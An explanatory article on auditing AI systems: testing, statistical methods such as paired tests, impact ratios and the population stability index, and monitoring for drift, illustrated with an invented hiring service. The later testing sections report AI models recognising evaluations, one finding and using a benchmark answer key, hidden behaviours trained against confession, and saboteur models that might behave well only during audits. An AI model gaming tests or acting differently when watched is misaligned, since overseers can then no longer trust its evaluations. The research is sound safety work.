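# Auditing AI systems: testing, monitoring and the tools that make audits easier

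## What an audit of an AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, and often of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a finding. Companies, regulators, journalists and academics audit products ranging from facial recognition to the large language models behind chatbots. The practice took its name and many of its methods from financial auditing and from field experiments on discrimination. It is young, and auditors still disagree about basics, such as whether a company can audit itself.

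### The parts of an audit

Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a service that screens job applications. The vendor pays a larger AI company, the model supplier, for access to the language model that reads the applications. An employer buys the service, submits every CV it receives, and gets back a score for each applicant and a shortlist of people to interview. The applicants have no say in this, and most probably do not know the service exists.

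An audit here needs an object to examine, which could be the scoring service, the language model alone or the vendor's working practices. It also needs criteria, for instance that equally qualified applicants get equal scores whatever their names, and evidence, which might be test results, logs, documents or interviews with staff. The finding is the auditor's judgement of whether the evidence shows that the object meets the criteria. The auditor reports it to the people who rely on it, such as the employer deciding whether to renew the contract, a regulator, a court or an applicant who suspects unfair treatment. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) defines an AI audit similarly, as an evaluation against specific criteria whose findings go to the auditee (the organisation under audit), the public or another party such as a regulator.

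An audit differs from other kinds of evaluation mainly because it judges a system against criteria. Suppose an engineer at the invented vendor reports that the service agrees with human recruiters on 81% of CVs. That measurement becomes part of an audit once somebody has said how much agreement is enough and why the recruiters' opinion is the right standard. Software cannot make these decisions. Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that ready-made fairness tools come with numerical definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy all at once, so a person has to decide which of them suits the case.

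### Testing and monitoring

Testing means giving a system chosen inputs, or examining a fixed version of it, to measure a property at one point in time. Monitoring means collecting and checking evidence repeatedly while the system is in use. Monitoring catches different faults from testing, even when tests are repeated often.

Suppose the invented screening service gives lower scores to applicants whose names are common in one ethnic minority. A tester writes 500 pairs of CVs, identical except for the name, and finds that the CVs with minority names score four points lower on average. Monitoring would probably miss this bias. The vendor may have no record of applicants' ethnicity, and even if it does, a gap in real applicants' scores could reflect differences in experience.

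Suppose the service passes all its tests in January, but in March the model supplier swaps in a newer language model that marks applicants down for long career breaks. The January results now describe a system that is no longer in use. An analyst monitoring the live figures sees the shortlisting rate for people with a break of a year or more drop from 22% to 9%, and looks for the cause. Rerunning the January tests would not have revealed the problem if none of the test CVs contained a career break.

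Changes of this sort are routine. *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a 2021 review of published algorithm audits, warned that frequent updates can quickly make findings out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, writing about developers of the most capable models in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), think a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Under their proposal, auditors would make periodic in-depth assessments of slow-changing things such as governance, review the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and leave the fast-changing parts to automated monitoring.

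### Where the idea comes from

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word "audit" to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, which in Roman times meant an official examination of spoken accounts. The modern history of auditing starts in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders could not watch the professional managers who handled their money, so they wanted someone to check the books. From the 1980s, financial auditors began to assess whether a company's processes would control future risks, as well as examining past transactions. Safety auditing developed separately, in response to dangerous workplaces in 19th-century Britain. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Many people now want much the same from an audit of an AI company.

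The other ancestor is the audit study, an experiment in which social scientists send out people or letters that differ in one trait and compare how others treat them. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, credit the original studies to government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who used them in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Mökander dates the method to the 1950s. His main example is a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with fictitious CVs. Those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. Because the researchers controlled which CV got which name, they could attribute the difference to the name and what employers inferred from it. The test of the invented screening service uses paired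 CVs in the same way, but a machine assesses them instead of an employer.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method on internet platforms. Their opening case is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents, which tended to list American's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was the reason the airline had built the system. In 1984, US regulators responded with a rule that let anyone ask for the criteria behind the ordering. Sandvig and colleagues thought that the public often needs to know such criteria even when nobody has broken a law. They also thought that one person's odd search result proves little when a platform personalises its results, so audits need systematic sampling. The method had to change for platforms, they noted, because the housing studies estimated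 how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine examines that particular search engine.

The 2014 paper set out five audit designs. A researcher can read the code, ask ordinary users what they saw, scrape results with automated queries, run "sock puppets" (programs that pose as users), or recruit a crowd of real people to run the queries. Four of the five need no cooperation from the platform, which was much of their appeal.

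Financial auditing and the audit study still have different aims. Mökander, following the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes the professional auditor's product as comfort, while researchers who ran audit studies often meant to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. Both kinds of auditing are now applied to AI. Journalists at ProPublica analysed a commercial tool that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The large accounting firms sell AI assurance to clients. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) expects traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital to shape the future of AI auditing, and asks researchers whose vision of auditing they have in mind when they use the word.

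### Who audits, and what they audit

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as the employer might examine the vendor in the invented example. In a third-party audit, an outsider independent of both does the examining. Quality management uses the terms this way, but researchers on AI audits often define them differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues define a second party as a contractor hired by the auditee, and a third party as someone who has no contract with the auditee. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise classes the big accounting firms and other paid audit companies as second parties. If the invented vendor pays a consultancy to audit its service, the consultancy may well advertise the audit as third-party, though these researchers would call it second-party.

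Academics audited the candidate-screening company pymetrics under contract, examining its code and testing it on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics promoted the result as a third-party audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to a clear precedent outside AI for auditors whose judgement suffered because the auditee had selected, paid or employed them.

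Definitions of an audit differ on whether the auditor must be independent. Mökander starts from auditing as an independent examination. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also includes independence in its definition, though it goes on to discuss audits by a company's own team. Brundage and colleagues reserve their term "frontier AI auditing" for third parties, since companies in other industries have a poor record of auditing themselves. Costanza-Chock and colleagues count internal reviews as audits. Their example is Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Internal auditors typically see more than other auditors but publish less. The wider definition seems more sensible, provided that the audit report states who did the work.

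Authors also disagree about what should be audited. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. Costanza-Chock and colleagues have in mind a whole product or decision system. Brundage and colleagues want to audit the company, because risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, and an accurate finding about one component can mislead people about the rest. In the screening service, for example, an auditor who tests only the language model learns nothing about the instructions that the vendor wraps around each CV, the cut-off score that the employer picks, or whether anyone at the vendor reads complaints. But an auditor who examines only the organisation can miss biased scores at a vendor whose paperwork is in order. Mökander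 calls the two approaches technology-oriented and process-oriented, and argues that a workable procedure needs both.

Legislators have started to make some of these choices. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes hiring systems as high-risk. As Verma and colleagues summarise it, the Act requires risk management, technical documentation, logs and a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's own requirements) for high-risk systems.

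### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only choose inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigned to the words it might have produced. White-box access gives the auditor the full model, including its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behaviour), and lets the auditor train it further. Casper and colleagues took these three terms from software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box access, for everything around the model, including documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

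They argue that black-box testing alone misses too much. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones will reveal faults, so a fault with a rare trigger can go undetected. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the fault. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input would change the output most, and use this to search for failures directly. The auditor can also train the model further, which can reveal harmful abilities that ordinary questions never trigger.

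*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. Querying a system is easy to repeat, works whatever the system's internals are, and yields evidence about the actual system under audit, which a document describing it may not. This does not really contradict Casper and colleagues, who are arguing about what a rigorous audit requires. In the invented example, though, the vendor could not grant white-box access to the language model because it has only black-box access itself. The auditor would have to ask the model supplier, which has no contract with the employer and little reason to help.

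Access also does no good if the evidence does not exist. Auditability means the features of a system and its records that let an auditor obtain the evidence needed. Researchers listed it among their principles for accountable algorithms in 2016. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from transparency, which concerns what information is available, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. If the vendor logs every score with the date and the model version, an auditor can reconstruct what happened to applicants in March, unless the vendor wipes the logs each month.

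### Why auditors need tools

In 2022 Costanza-Chock and colleagues published a survey of 152 people in and around the field, most of them in the US, the UK and the EU. Only 56 had ever taken part in an audit, so the percentages about audit practice describe a few dozen people. Just 7% reported a standardised framework and set of tools for their audit process. When asked about specific ready-made tools, 38% said they used none, so most auditors used at least one and built the rest of the audit themselves.

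The auditors favoured quantitative checks. While 77% assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, 51% looked at whether people had a working way to report harm. No first-party auditors lacked necessary access to data or technical aspects of the system, but 58% of second-party auditors (contractors, in this survey) and half of third-party auditors did. The auditors also could not easily learn from one another. Of 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

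*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and an analysis of 435 audit tools, up from 390 in an earlier version. It sorts the tools into seven stages of an audit and finds that tool-makers have concentrated on evaluation and neglected what comes before and after it.

| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Earlier count (390 tools) | Later count (435 tools) |
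|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 | 45 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose and record the criteria | 184 | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Reach a company's data or model through a controlled channel | 12 | 13 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence from outside, by scraping or from volunteers | 42 | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain behaviour | 116 | 126 |
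| Audit communication | Present the results to others | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for action on the results | 13 | 14 |

The stage counts add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because a few tools serve two stages. Standards and performance analysis account for nearly three quarters of the entries. Even in these categories, the practitioners found many checklists and statements of principle too vague to apply or too narrowly focused on fairness, and some doubted that popular methods for explaining a model's behaviour were valid.

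Getting data was among practitioners' most frequent complaints. Companies decide what data their official channels provide, and can raise the price of access or close the channels. Auditors who collect data from outside the company write scrapers that keep breaking, and those in the US worry about being prosecuted under a computer-crime law if they violate a website's terms of service. The inventory included no tool for cleaning and managing audit data, which one government auditor said was 90% of the work. Practitioners also wanted better ways to involve the people a system affects without exploiting them.

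There is little sign that these gaps have closed. In 2025, Verma and colleagues still listed the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments of frontier systems relied on public information and publicly available products, and rated the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

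Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several families of tools, each for a different part of this problem, as the invented screening service roughly illustrates. Standard trustworthiness metrics are defined measurements of properties such as fairness or robustness. Without them, two auditors of the service might measure "fairness" differently and get results that nobody can compare. A FactSheet, a structured record that a supplier fills in about its own AI service, gives the employer's auditor a starting point besides marketing material. Governance frameworks assign roles and record-keeping within the vendor, so the auditor can find out who approved the March model change and see a record of it. Supply-chain analysis examines the language model that the vendor bought and cannot see into, along with the data and labour behind it. A social impact statement records whom the makers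 think the service could hurt and who will answer for it, which brings the applicants into the audit before any of them has lost a job because of the service. Certification helps an employer who has neither the time nor the skill to check the auditor's work. None of these tools can make a vendor act on an auditor's findings, and 80% of the auditors in the 2022 survey had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

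## Testing: measuring how a system behaves

A test starts from a claim, which the tester must turn into a question with a measurable answer. Suppose the vendor in the invented example advertises its screening service as fair. A tester might ask whether, among the people who applied to this employer between January and June, the service shortlisted one ethnic group less often than another, or whether an applicant's score changes when only the name on the CV changes. A service can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other.

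*Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it solves the user's problem. If the specification asks for a score between 0 and 100 for every CV, the screening service passes verification if it produces one. Validation is harder because someone has to find out whether the high scorers are the people the employer should interview.

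Next the tester chooses the population that the results should apply to, and inputs that represent it. Results for graduates applying to a bank may not hold for warehouse workers. *Measure*, part of a risk-management playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends comparing the people the designers had in mind with those the system actually deals with. It also recommends breaking results down by group, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

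The tester then picks a statistic and a threshold, and should write both down before seeing any results. If a tester uses twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A vendor could also report only the measures that came out well. NIST therefore wants organisations to record why they chose a metric, which others they considered, and which risks they decided not to measure.

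Running the test is often the easy part, provided the tester records the date, the model version, the vendor's instructions to the model and the employer's cut-off score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can score 71 one minute and 74 the next. The tester should therefore submit each CV several times. The report then gives the test conditions and the result with a margin of error, because the employer could not tell from a "pass" alone whether the service met the threshold easily or narrowly.

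### Paired tests

In a paired test, two inputs differ in only one attribute, so a systematic difference between the outputs must come from that attribute. In the invented example, CVs with minority names scored an average of four points lower across 500 pairs. To see how far chance could explain this gap, the tester calculates the difference in scores within each pair and checks how much the 500 differences vary. If their standard deviation is 10 points, the standard error of the average is 10/√500, or about 0.45. The 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value) then runs from 3.1 to 4.9 points.

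Pairing makes the test much more precise because both CVs in a pair are of the same quality, so quality cancels out when their scores are compared. CVs vary widely in quality, so suppose the standard deviation of the scores themselves is 20. If the tester had put minority names on 500 CVs and majority names on 500 unrelated ones, the standard error would be 20 × √(2/500), or 1.26, and the interval would run from 1.5 to 6.5 points.

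It is hard to change only one thing between two CVs. A first name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so a careful tester uses many names. A service can also pass the test and still disadvantage the minority through some other part of the CV. Adel and colleagues point out that a modern model can infer race with high precision from an address, even after the developer has deleted the race field. The paired test would miss this because the two CVs in a pair share an address.

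### The impact ratio and its margin of error

To find out what happens to real applicants, the tester compares selection rates. Suppose the invented service selects 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B, which gives rates of 40% and 30%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. New York City's hiring-audit law requires auditors to calculate such ratios. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the service seems to fail.

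A different 1,500 applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio, though, and the tester needs to know how different. Statisticians usually work this out on the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself has a lopsided distribution. A selection rate *p* among *n* applicants has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Taking the logarithm divides this by *p*², approximately, which leaves (1 − *p*)/(*np*), and *np* is simply the number of people selected. So the variances are:

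- group A: 0.6/400 = 0.00150
- group B: 0.7/150 = 0.00467

The two samples are independent, so their variances add up to 0.00617. The square root, 0.0785, is the standard error of the log ratio. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, so going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.442 to −0.134. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.64 to 0.87 for the impact ratio.

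The interval excludes 1, the value for equal treatment, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups. But the interval includes 0.8. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, about one sample in five would still give a ratio of 0.75 or lower. The tester can therefore report that the service selects group B less often, but cannot yet say whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

More applicants would narrow the interval, but slowly. With the same selection rates and four times as many applicants, it would run from 0.69 to 0.81, which still just includes the 0.8 threshold. With ten times as many, it would run from 0.71 to 0.79. The upper end drops below 0.8 at about 8,550 applicants in total. Many employers will never have that many, so a tester may pool data from several of the vendor's customers, though this can hide one customer whose ratio is much worse. The interval covers only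 sampling error, however large the sample. If group B's applicants had less experience on average, the ratio would not show how much of the gap that explains, so testers also want paired tests.

### Stopping early

Submitting CVs costs money, so an auditor who sees a huge gap after 60 pairs will want to stop. But an auditor who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly accuse an unbiased service about 19% of the time. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let auditors check repeatedly without this increase in false accusations.

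One version works like a bet. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each pair in which the two scores differ, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1.2 if the majority name scored higher and by 0.8 if the minority name did. If the service is unbiased, both outcomes are equally likely, and because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, the stake doesn't grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore report bias as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false accusation.

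Stopping early can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. If the majority name wins 60% of the time, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 150 pairs on average; if it wins 70% of the time, this takes roughly 50. The auditor still has to set a maximum number of pairs, since the stake will usually never reach 20 if the service is unbiased. A test that stops early also tends to exaggerate the size of the gap, because it is more likely to stop during a run of extreme results.

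### What each kind of access allows

Everything so far needs only black-box access. Casper and colleagues set out which techniques become possible with more.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit chosen inputs; search for failures by hand or automated trial and error | That a failure exists, and how common it is among the chosen inputs |
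| Grey-box | Also use partial internal information, such as the probabilities of alternative words | How close the system came to a different answer |
| White-box | Calculate which input changes matter most; read or alter internal activity; train the model further | Where in the model a fault arises, and whether safety training has merely hidden a harmful ability |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Whether a fault comes from the data or the design, and how the developer responded to it |

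Part of their argument that black-box access is insufficient is logical. A tester can prove that a fault exists by querying a system, but no finite number of queries can prove that there is none without further assumptions. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user. A tester could try hundreds of conversations to see whether a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. But the tester would have much stronger evidence that it does not if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

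A black-box tester also cannot separate the model from the filters the developer has put around it. Asking a language model to explain an answer does not help much, because the explanation often differs from the process that produced the answer.

Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals might misuse. Casper and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could run white-box methods through an interface that withholds the weights, or develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors who need less restricted access could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and professional rules. Employees may pose a greater risk than auditors,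 since rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

In 2024 the same researchers still considered the design of a flexible and secure interface an open problem, partly because some calculations that look harmless would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. They also thought that developers had self-interested reasons to refuse, since a thorough audit could expose poor performance and create legal liability. Brundage and colleagues add another possible safeguard, in which an AI system summarises material that is too sensitive for the auditors to read, though the auditors would have to trust that system.

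### When the test differs from ordinary use

A tester can do all this properly and still get a misleading answer, because the system behaves differently outside the test. Sometimes the test inputs differ from those the system receives in use. Adel and colleagues give the example of brain scans. People seldom have one without a reason, so a collection of scans can contain far more diseased brains than healthy ones. A tester's invented CVs are probably also tidier than real ones. Sometimes the tester examines the wrong version, such as the supplier's language model without the vendor's instructions. Careful records address most of these problems, at least until the vendor changes the service after release.

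Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Regulators call such software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to AI, classifies six cases by how the system behaves, and proposes a forensic procedure for finding others. It treats defeat devices that emerge from training, without anyone installing them, as the most consequential kind.

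The invented vendor could easily rig its software to pass the paired test. Two CVs that differ only in the name are simple to detect, so the software could store every CV for a week and give any near-duplicates the same score. The test would then find no gap, but real applicants, whose CVs have no near-duplicates, would still lose their four points. The vendor could also send the auditor's queries to a fairer model than the one its customers use. Asking for explanations might not expose this, since Casper and colleagues cite research in which black-box explanation methods produced misleading accounts of harmful decisions.

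The auditor's best defence is to look like a customer by submitting CVs through an ordinary account, leaving weeks between the two CVs in a pair, and varying their wording. The auditor can also resubmit real applicants' CVs and compare the scores with those the employer received. These methods cannot rule out deception by a determined vendor. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest lets auditors rule out significant deception by the auditee. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

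In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that works whatever causes the difference. The auditor presents the same tasks in a context that resembles a test and in one that resembles ordinary use, then subtracts the second result from the first. This is in effect a paired test in which the context is changed. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, under a limit of 10%. If other evidence indicates that scheming is 20 percentage points more common in ordinary use, the rate there is 25%, which is above the limit.

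They also prove that an average over tests and ordinary use cannot reveal the gap between them. A model that behaves well in every test and never in ordinary use averages 50%, as does a model that behaves well half the time in both. Even when the gap is large, a model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can do it, but claims about how often it will do so in ordinary use are weaker. Some tests, such as competition problems, have no ordinary-use version, so the auditor cannot estimate the gap.

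### Language models that recognise tests

In March 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Opus 4.6 behaved on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model flagged the questions as oddly specific, inferred which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it, so the score no longer measured research ability alone. They say this does not require the model to be "aware" in a philosophical sense, only that the context of a test affects its behaviour.

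Today's models can often tell a test from real use when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each was a test. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three commercial families did best, so later models may well do better. Some of the measured differences came from the transcripts. In a separate experiment, six models judged sessions with one another, and all six rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

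This is little evidence of whether a model recognises tests unprompted. Developers usually estimate that by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks in safety tests of the model Beam with the rate in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules. The comparison is a sensible way to check whether tests seem contrived, but Beam's developers acknowledge that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

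Counting only spontaneous mentions of being tested can make a newer model seem less likely to notice tests than its predecessor, even when it identifies more of them if asked. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, after each session whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of tests identified rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

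An auditor with white-box access could look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six openly available models to separate test prompts from real users' prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the measure that Li and colleagues used. Yet in a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion. Anthropic found a similar contrast with a method that translates internal activity into words. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the method detected signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations.

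Such results are hard to check. Benchmark questions differ from real users' messages in style and subject, so a classifier may separate the two without showing that the model judged any particular prompt to be a test. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that it was in a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The sign gave them a record of the model's judgement in each conversation. They then tried to predict the sign with ten simple classifiers, 22 measures from a method that translates the model's internal activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. None of these predicted it reliably.

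The experiment is limited because the trained model mostly recognised questions that look like exam questions. It used the sign on nearly every question from a multiple-choice exam but on few of the harmful requests in safety benchmarks. Still, a failure on such obvious cues is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect subtler recognition.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had small effects at most. The effect probably varies with the model and the behaviour. Even so, Heidari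 and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to question another model over many steps, forms a hypothesis and reports what it finds. Developers want such agents because expert auditors are scarce and there are many models to check. Researchers measure an agent's accuracy by training a known fault into a model and checking whether the agent finds it.

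Anthropic described three agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* in July 2025. The first investigates a model that has a hidden goal. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a supervising process pooled the findings of many copies, because single agents tended to keep pursuing their first idea. The second writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a person had to read the transcripts. Anthropic had developed the first agent on the same hidden-goal puzzle used to test it, so the 42% may overstate its ability.

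*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger trial. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained not to confess it. An agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

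White-box tools did worse than that. On the easiest group of models they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession they lowered it slightly. These results count against the view that deeper access makes for better audits, but they don't refute it. The agent often used its tools badly or followed false leads, and the main results all come from versions of one underlying model. The best-performing tool also needs more than chat access, since it feeds the target raw text outside the usual chat format. The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none, because all 56 models had something to find.

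In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An auditing agent called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who did not know which were saboteurs had two hours to classify the five models. The researcher got all of them right, which coin-flipping would achieve about 3% of the time.

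The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but their high scores had little effect on averages that included thousands of others, many of which showed scattered misbehaviour unrelated to sabotage. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit report that gives only average scores can therefore hide the most important evidence.

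These models did not try to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model which recognised Petri's artificial scenarios might behave well throughout an audit and sabotage real work afterwards. Anthropic has since tried to make the scenarios more convincing, and in March 2026 it introduced a measure of how easily its audit transcripts can be told apart from real use. For a narrow question, such as the name gap in the invented screening service, a paired test is cheaper than an agent and gives a margin of error. Agents are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

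## Monitoring: checking a system after release

A test result describes one version of a system, with one set of settings, on inputs from one period. All of these can change after release. In the invented example, the employer starts hiring for warehouses as well as offices, and more applicants use chatbots to polish their CVs, so strong and weak applications begin to look alike. In addition to the model supplier's swap in March, the vendor rewrites the instructions that go with each CV and adds a filter for suspicious files, and an update to the PDF text extractor makes it drop every second page. The employer raises the cut-off score from 60 to 70. The January test may have been correct and still be a poor guide to what happens to an applicant in June.

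Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. Some causes of drift leave a record, such as a new version number, so statistics are needed only to detect unannounced changes.

### Setting up a monitor

Monitoring starts with a log. For each application, the vendor in the example would record the date, the score, whether the applicant made the shortlist, the cut-off, and the versions of the model and the instructions. The vendor would also need to record any trait it has reason to worry about, such as a long career break, and later, whom the employer hired.

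The analyst then picks a reference period to compare new data with. The period the last audit covered is the natural choice, because people are relying on that audit's finding. But because hiring is seasonal, it may be fairer to compare September's graduates with those of the previous September.

Next, the vendor chooses a statistic and a threshold for raising an alarm, both fixed in advance. A named person has to respond to each alarm, first checking for mundane causes such as duplicated records. That person can then resubmit a fixed set of CVs whose January scores are on file. If their average score has moved, the service has changed. Otherwise, the alarm probably reflects a change in the applicants. Somebody with the authority to suspend the service or restore the old model then has until a set deadline to decide what to do. The vendor should also record which alarms it dismissed and why,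 since an auditor will want to see this.

Finally, the vendor and the auditor agree on what triggers a new audit. For the screening service, this could be a new language model, a confirmed alarm that nobody can explain, a serious complaint, or the passing of a year.

### The population stability index

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether people applying for credit still resemble the people for whom they built a scoring model. It works equally well on scores. The analyst divides the scores into bands and calculates each band's share in the reference period, *p*, and in the current period, *q*. The index is the sum over all bands:

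PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose that in January the screening service put 25% of applicants in the low band, 50% in the middle and 25% in the high band. After the model change in March, the shares were 15%, 45% and 40%.

| Score band | *p* | *q* | *q* − *p* | ln(*q*/*p*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
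| High | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.470 | 0.071 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | | 0.127 |

The index is about 0.13. The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. If a band is empty in one of the periods, the index has no finite value, and the analyst has to merge bands.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The change in the screening service therefore counts as small. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives these thresholds and describes the main objection to them, that they are the same regardless of the number of people or bands.

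The objection is serious. With 100 applicants in each period and three bands, chance alone produces an index above 0.12 about one time in 20, so 0.13 is weak evidence of any change. With 1,000 applicants in each period, that limit falls to 0.012, and 0.13 is overwhelming evidence. With ten bands and only 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces an index above the "substantial" mark of 0.25 roughly one time in five. The thresholds are still a rough guide to the size of a change, whereas a significance test is not, because even a trivial change is significant in a large enough sample. An analyst should report the index together with the limit that chance alone would exceed about one time in 20.

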